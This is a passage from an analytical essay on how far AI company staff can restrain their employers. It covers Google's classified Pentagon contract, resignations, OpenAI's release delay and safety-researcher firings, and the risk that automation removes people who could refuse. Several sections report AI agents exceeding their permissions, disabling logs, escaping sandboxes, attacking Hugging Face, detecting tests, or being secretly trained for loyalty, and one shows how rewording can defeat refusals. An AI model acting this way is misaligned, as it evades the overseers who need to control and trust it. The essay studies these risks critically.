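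Nobody ever rejected the framework, but nobody had evaluated it when the contract was signed. Turner concludes from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. That is possible, but the terms would be the same if Dean had pressed Pichai in private and failed to persuade him. Turner knew of one other senior person who worked hard to stop the deal and failed.

### The April letter and Google's answer

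In late April about 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The number later grew to about a thousand, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The demand was much broader than the red lines in the February letters. The signers wrote that rejecting every classified workload was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harms, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. If a company can't see which uses are harmful, it can be sure of avoiding them only by refusing every use. Turner thought this was the wrong line to draw, since some classified work is useful and harmless, but he signed because he preferred it to no line.

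The press reported Google's contract on 27 April, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously said that many colleagues did not know Google had negotiated a contract, let alone signed one, and that some had never heard of the letter opposing it.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to. In public, it stood by the industry consensus on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hassabis argued that Google has to work with governments for democratic values to prevail, and that its AI principles had not changed. Under those principles, the company goes ahead when the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Some managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access to the models.

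Turner disputed each of these points. He replied that Google could not weigh the harms of uses it would never see, and that the principles had plainly changed in 2025. He also guessed that "API access" meant a copy of Gemini on servers inside the military's own network, where Google could observe nothing. His guess fits what Anthropic told the courts about Claude.

Hassabis has also argued that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, and that people with good intentions do more by staying involved in decisions. Turner asked what that involvement had achieved, given that the contract placed no binding limits on the Pentagon over weapons or surveillance. The question is fair, although Google did ask for firmer limits before accepting weaker ones, and outsiders cannot tell who inside the company pushed for the firmer ones. Sofia Liguori told Bloomberg that management had responded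 to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust the leadership, and that everything was "left very broad".

Google did withdraw from one military project, a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their movements), after an internal ethics review. No public evidence connects the withdrawal to the petitions. The withdrawal does show that a review inside Google could still stop a project when its purpose was plain from the description. The classified contract specified no particular purpose, so the same reviewers would have had much less to examine.

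### Who left Google

Turner resigned after the contract was signed. He has said that he could not do any more work for the company, that he left without another job, and that he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, told colleagues in a farewell note on 18 May that he had no choice but to leave. According to TechSpot, he found no reassurance in the phrase "any lawful purpose" because he believed the current American government had repeatedly broken international law. He also objected to Google's retreat from its carbon-neutral goals. "None of this is being debated or communicated within the company", he wrote, as quoted in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. He served his notice until the end of August.

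When Turner published his account in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving. Liguori left in October. In her letter to DeepMind colleagues she urged them to "stay human", and she told Biddle that she could not keep working for a company that was helping to make it easier to escalate the brutality of war. Others protested but stayed, including Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the arrangement and was still at the company when Turner's account appeared.

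Dean left in early August, after Pichai tried to keep him. Turner welcomed the news as consistent with the pledge on autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information showed he had left because of the Pentagon deal. There were other possible reasons: Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, several leading researchers had gone to rival laboratories, and in the same week Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

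Even if Dean left because of the contract, the departure came three months too late to affect its terms. A resignation has the most influence while the employer still hopes to prevent it. Once the employee has left, the company can only take it as a warning about who might leave next.

### Why Google kept the contract this time

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When most staff found out | About six months after Google won it | When it was signed, or later |
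| Stated purpose | Picking out objects in drone footage | Any lawful use |
| Signatures | Over 4,000, about 5% of Google's staff | About 1,000, about 0.5% of Alphabet's |
| Known resignations over it | About a dozen | At least three |
| Cost of giving way | Losing the follow-on work | Losing the contract, and perhaps a supply-chain designation |
| Outcome | Google let it lapse | Google kept it |

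Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gave the reporter Beatrice Nolan two explanations. One was the job market, where layoffs have made tech workers less confident and companies hope that AI may replace some engineers. This explains the small number of signatures across Alphabet well, but it is a poor explanation for the researchers who build Gemini, because rivals were hiring them away from Google in the same months. Those researchers had plenty of leverage as individuals, but few used it against the contract.

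Her other explanation was that Google had learned from Maven and made it harder for employees to organise. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Organising was still possible within DeepMind, where Turner's petition gathered 250 signatures in a day or two through one message and some private follow-up. Reaching the rest of the company was evidently harder, if some employees had not heard of the April letter a week after its publication.

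Secrecy made that problem worse and gave staff less time to respond. Maven's opponents had nearly three months between the first press reports and Google's decision, and that contract was due to expire anyway. Most employees heard of the 2026 contract only after Google had signed it. Gemini was also already built, so they had no unfinished work to refuse, unlike the nine engineers who held up the air gap in 2018.

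#### Other suppliers and the threat of retaliation

Google could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, but that does not by itself explain why it signed. Other suppliers were available in 2018 too, and Google still gave up Maven. Since then, the options for employees who wanted to leave had changed. If most of the large employers have signed the same clause, a researcher who resigns on principle has few places to go, and Google has less reason to fear losing people to a competitor over its contract.

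The threat of retaliation was new. In 2018 Pentagon officials criticised Google harshly, but nobody tried to cut the company off from its other customers. By 2026 Google had seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose all thousand signers of the April letter had resigned, costing Google $500,000 each, or $500 million in total. If its executives saw even a 10% chance that refusing would lose the company $5 billion in business, the expected loss would have been just as large. These figures are invented, but Anthropic told a court that its designation could cost it billions, and Google has far more business to lose.

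Fear of the government cannot be the whole explanation, because Google was already moving towards this contract when refusing would still have been safe. It had returned to Pentagon work by 2022 and had removed its ban on weapons a year before the ultimatum.

#### Whether opinion had changed

Staff may object less to defence work than they did in 2018. The February letter asked for two specific limits, while the Maven protesters wanted Google out of "the business of war" altogether. But the April letter asked for an end to all classified work. The smaller share of signers is also a poor measure of consent, because many people did not know there was anything to sign and others may have been afraid to sign.

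Some military opinion on autonomous weapons had moved closer to the protesters' view. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had run Project Maven, the programme that the 2018 protesters opposed. He wrote in February 2026 that no language model in its current form should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and he sympathised with Anthropic.

OpenAI faced the same government, job market and rival suppliers as Google, yet it reopened its agreement within three days. Its deal was the first signed after Anthropic's refusal, and OpenAI had published the main clause. Google signed two months later and said little. The anonymous DeepMind researcher thought the company was hoping that people had moved on and would accept such contracts as normal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found it "disappointing" that Google's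 terms, which he judged "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, had drawn less debate. Publicity therefore seems to have mattered more than the job market, although amending a contract, as OpenAI did, was a smaller concession than the complete withdrawal Google's staff wanted.

### The Pentagon's memory of 2018

The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after its employees objected. A former official told the newspaper that the signatures on the court brief had added to these worries, and that some in the administration feared Google might back out again. Turner, who had recruited nearly half of the Google signers, including Dean, believes his recruiting contributed to the hesitation. Bloomberg's reporters write that Google's 2018 break with the Pentagon had set back the department's development of military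 AI.

If staff protest makes a company look unreliable to military customers for eight years, it harms the company much more than losing one contract renewal. An executive who remembers that harm might avoid military work that staff are likely to oppose. Google's executives may have concluded instead that they had to show the Pentagon they could keep a commitment whatever their employees thought.

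The Pentagon signed with Google about six weeks after the report despite its distrust, which may have affected the terms. Officials who feared another staff revolt had good reason to insist that Google give up any veto and control of its safety filters. OpenAI says it kept control of its own filters. Distrust is only a possible explanation for the difference, because the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" from every supplier. If it is correct, the success of the Maven protest helped to produce a contract that left Google's staff with less to appeal to in 2026.

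## Whether staff can stop the release of an unsafe model

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to clear a backlog of discharge letters. The agent lacks permission to open some of the records, so it gets around the restriction and switches off the log that would have shown what it did. Neither a usage policy nor an identity check would have prevented this, because the hospital wanted nothing harmful and the danger came from the model.

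Staff are better placed to stop an unsafe release than to stop misuse. Google's engineers could not find out what the Pentagon did with Gemini, but the people who test a new model see how it behaves before any customer does. The objection that unelected employees would overrule a government is also much weaker here, because voters don't choose release dates. And holding back a model doesn't hand work to a competitor, as turning down a contract may. A rival may still release an equally unsafe model, and developers often give this as their reason for carrying on.

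A mistaken objection also costs less, since the company can release the model later. Suppose one release in 50 would cause $10 billion of damage, and a short delay for further testing costs $100 million. Delaying all 50 would cost $5 billion, so the delays would save money on average if the extra testing caught the dangerous model more than half the time.

### Who sees the warning signs

The researchers who run a developer's safety tests see the results first. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews them and advises the executives, who decide whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees launches and can delay them. Most other employees see a summary, and the public gets a report on the day of release.

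A model that a company uses only internally has no release date, so these steps may come after the danger. In the summer of 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took actions nobody had asked for, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). An employee with a veto over releases could not have prevented either incident without a say over the tests or the training.

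Test results can also mislead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A clean result may therefore show only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. An engineer who suspects this has a reason for more testing, but no proof to show an executive who wants to launch.

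### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

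This is the clearest public case of staff concerns holding up a model, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It was the company's second pause in three months, KQED reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so the delay held back an improvement rather than its main product. The researchers' concerns may still have been important, but they reached executives who had strong reasons to listen.

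The first pause had shown that a pause may set a company back very little. Heath reported it on 18 August, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it began training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

An engineer who wants to stop a launch has a stronger case if she can point to a rule. Anthropic had such a rule from September 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. An employee who saw a dangerous test result could then argue that the company had already agreed to stop. A version of the policy from October 2024 also gave employees an anonymous way to report breaches.

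Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety measures. These documents give employees and outsiders more information, but an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous can no longer quote the old promise to her managers and has to persuade them. Google's employees also lost a policy they could quote when the company removed its ban on weapons.

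No staff petition against the change is publicly known. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on Anthropic's safeguards, had resigned about two weeks earlier with a public warning about the state of the world, but did not present his departure as a protest against the policy. Many employees may have agreed with Kaplan's reasoning, which is a version of the argument that someone else will do the work anyway.

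### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can also take a concern to an outside body. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to audit the Hugging Face incident. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at the company. On 1 October the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

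OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and later that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details.

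In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer the accusations one at a time. They say Korbak talked to METR because that was his job, while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They say Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to end her access when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. All three deny leaking a story about the design of OpenAI's latest models to the press.

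The evidence does not show who is right. A developer has good reason to control what information leaves the company, since details of an unreleased model could help competitors or hackers, and OpenAI may have facts that it cannot publish. But the researchers' main complaint holds either way. If OpenAI dismisses people without telling their colleagues which rule they broke, anyone who works with an outside auditor has to guess what is allowed. Wang warned on social media that employees who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why".

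Even a modest loss of confidence among staff could make it much less likely that anyone objects. Suppose 20 people see a troubling test result and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is about 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 3%, the chance that anyone objects falls to about 46%.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to reaffirm its plans for outside auditors. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. An auditor with that access is much harder to intimidate than an employee, because the company does not control her salary or shares. But the company can still end the arrangement, as the researchers feared it would.

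### Warning the public

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. They also pointed out that whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

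The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take back someone's shares for it;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other methods have failed.

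OpenAI had begun to meet the first demand weeks earlier, after it became public that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign his exit agreement. California later required the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, and it was the most radical because it would protect an employee who reveals a company's secrets on her own judgement. The thirteen limited it to cases where internal routes had failed, but an employee and her manager will often disagree about whether an answer she dislikes counts as a failure.

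Two years later, a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. The statement's website listed 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and Nolan puts the total above 1,300. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise.

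The two men could sign without contradicting themselves because they wanted to be able to slow down together, and thought any company would lose too much by doing it alone. John Schulman, another signer, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees had tried to solve the same bargaining problem by asking both companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The July signers instead asked a government for help and did not promise to withhold any work, so they put no pressure on a particular launch.

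Speaking for himself, Pachocki went further. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Unlike a junior researcher, Pachocki helps decide how OpenAI uses its computing power, so his statement is better evidence of what OpenAI might do than any petition.

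### Resignations in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere.

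Eleven days after Leike's statement, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The two resignations and the bad publicity around them probably contributed to that decision, though OpenAI had also just begun training a new model. The resignations did not save the team that Leike had left to defend. Altman sat on the committee at first, but in September 2024 OpenAI removed him and gave the committee's independent members authority to delay a release. Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to this committee in 2026.

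Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

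Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss him as someone with money to gain, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He resigned because of where he thought the industry was heading, and he reported no failed test that Anthropic could repeat or an outsider could check.

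His former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees worried more, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's response, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

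Staff often fail to object to misuse because they do not know about it. At Anthropic in September 2026, however, the people with the best information believed the danger was extreme, said so publicly under their own names, and stayed. Someone in Hubinger's position has a serious argument for staying, since the person who leads alignment research may do more good inside the company than a replacement would. But Marks described companies making the same argument about their competitors, and nobody stops as long as everyone accepts it.

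Coxon resigned just before chief executives changed what they were willing to say. Within days, at a staff meeting, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because that summer's escapes had already alarmed the industry and over a thousand employees had signed the July statement. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look careful and another to keep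 releasing models.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years, having written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, which suggests that a new procedure alone would not have satisfied him.

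### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

The most effective staff revolt in the AI industry weakened a safety check, the power of OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss the chief executive. The board controlled OpenAI, and its members had a duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Three days later, nearly all of the company's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The final count was 738 of about 770 employees. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned within five days of his removal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

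The staff had advantages that opponents of the Pentagon contracts later lacked. They knew at once what had happened, the signatures showed each of them how many others were prepared to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had a financial interest in their demand being met, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed along with the company. By contrast, a person who refuses to release an unsafe model usually puts the value of her shares at risk.

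The board may not have been protecting the public from anything. It barely explained the dismissal at the time, and many employees had good reason to think it was destroying their company for no purpose. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board was trying to deal with a problem that would worry an engineer with a bad test result.

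Whether or not the revolt was justified, it showed later boards that they might be unable to remove a popular chief executive. Staff can use their leverage for any cause most of them support, and in 2023 most of them supported the chief executive. A developer that relies on its employees to restrain its leaders should therefore expect them to protect those leaders sometimes.

### Automation and the people who can refuse

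All these protests, including the one in 2023, had some force because the company needed the people who took part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need. Rulers have always depended on many other people, such as soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without needing many people to cooperate. The paper includes the leaders of AI companies among those who might do this.

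The argument about coups also applies to dangerous launches. At present, the people who build, test and release a model have to know something about it. If AI agents do more of this work, fewer people need to know, and a manager who wants to release an unsafe model has fewer people to persuade.

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

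Engineers still direct and review the work, so these figures do not show that fewer people know what Anthropic is building. But people learn less from reviewing code than from writing it. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. To read every line in an eight-hour day, she would have to read more than nine a minute without a break. She will check that the code works but miss much of what it is for, unless she asks.

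If automation also shrinks the team, an objection becomes much less likely. If each informed person has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 64% in a team of 50 but only about 10% in a team of five. Each person on the smaller team might be harder to replace, but only if an agent can't take over her work.

Automation could help staff too. An engineer with a capable agent could search far more of her company's code, test logs and plans than she could read alone, and might notice a problem that nobody had thought to mention. This depends on the company letting her agent see those records.

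### Models that refuse illegitimate orders

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused, developers could train it to refuse as well. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments set rules against AI helping anyone seize power illegitimately, apply them to the models that companies use internally, and have outsiders check that models follow them. Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

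A model trained to refuse reliably could be more dependable than any human workforce. Soldiers and engineers may comply because they have families to support and careers to protect. If the model refused, every copy would refuse, so a manager could not get around the refusal by trying another copy.

The same uniformity makes failure more serious. A team of fifty people may include one who refuses, but fifty copies of a model all share any blind spot it has. The person giving the orders can also reword a request and try again. If a model wrongly complies 5% of the time, and each rewording gives an independent chance, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. A human who had turned down the first request would recognise the second, and might warn a colleague or a journalist. A fresh copy of a model usually has no record of earlier requests, and nobody outside the company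 that received its refusal may ever learn of it.

Like an engineer, a model has trouble seeing what its work is for. Someone with an illegitimate plan could divide it into ordinary tasks for different copies of the model, much as the group in Yemen split its missile work across sessions.

The people who control a model's training can decide what it will refuse. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-use Claude models, but the company trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about leaders who could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. Such a model might pass every test, refuse everyone else's illegitimate orders, and help train its successors to be loyal to the same leaders. Outside auditors might detect this loyalty, but nobody has shown that they could do so reliably.

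People will also disagree about which orders are illegitimate. A model that refuses to help a general with a lawful operation overrules an elected government, though nobody voted for the model or can cross-examine it. A narrow rule against helping with clearly illegitimate orders, such as cancelling an election, avoids much of this difficulty but does not cover most disputed uses.

The idea offers the least protection against an unsafe model. If researchers suspect that a model has aims its makers did not intend, they can't rely on its judgement about whether to release it. They also want it to accept correction and shutdown, so they have to teach it to refuse some orders from its makers without resisting their control. Anthropic lets Claude decline a task openly, but not deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. If Claude declines, the company can give the task to another model.

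A developer could use an older, better understood model to evaluate the new one. But the older model may share training data and some flaws with the new one, and it would be less capable. Someone would still have to read the evaluation and be willing to delay the launch because of it.
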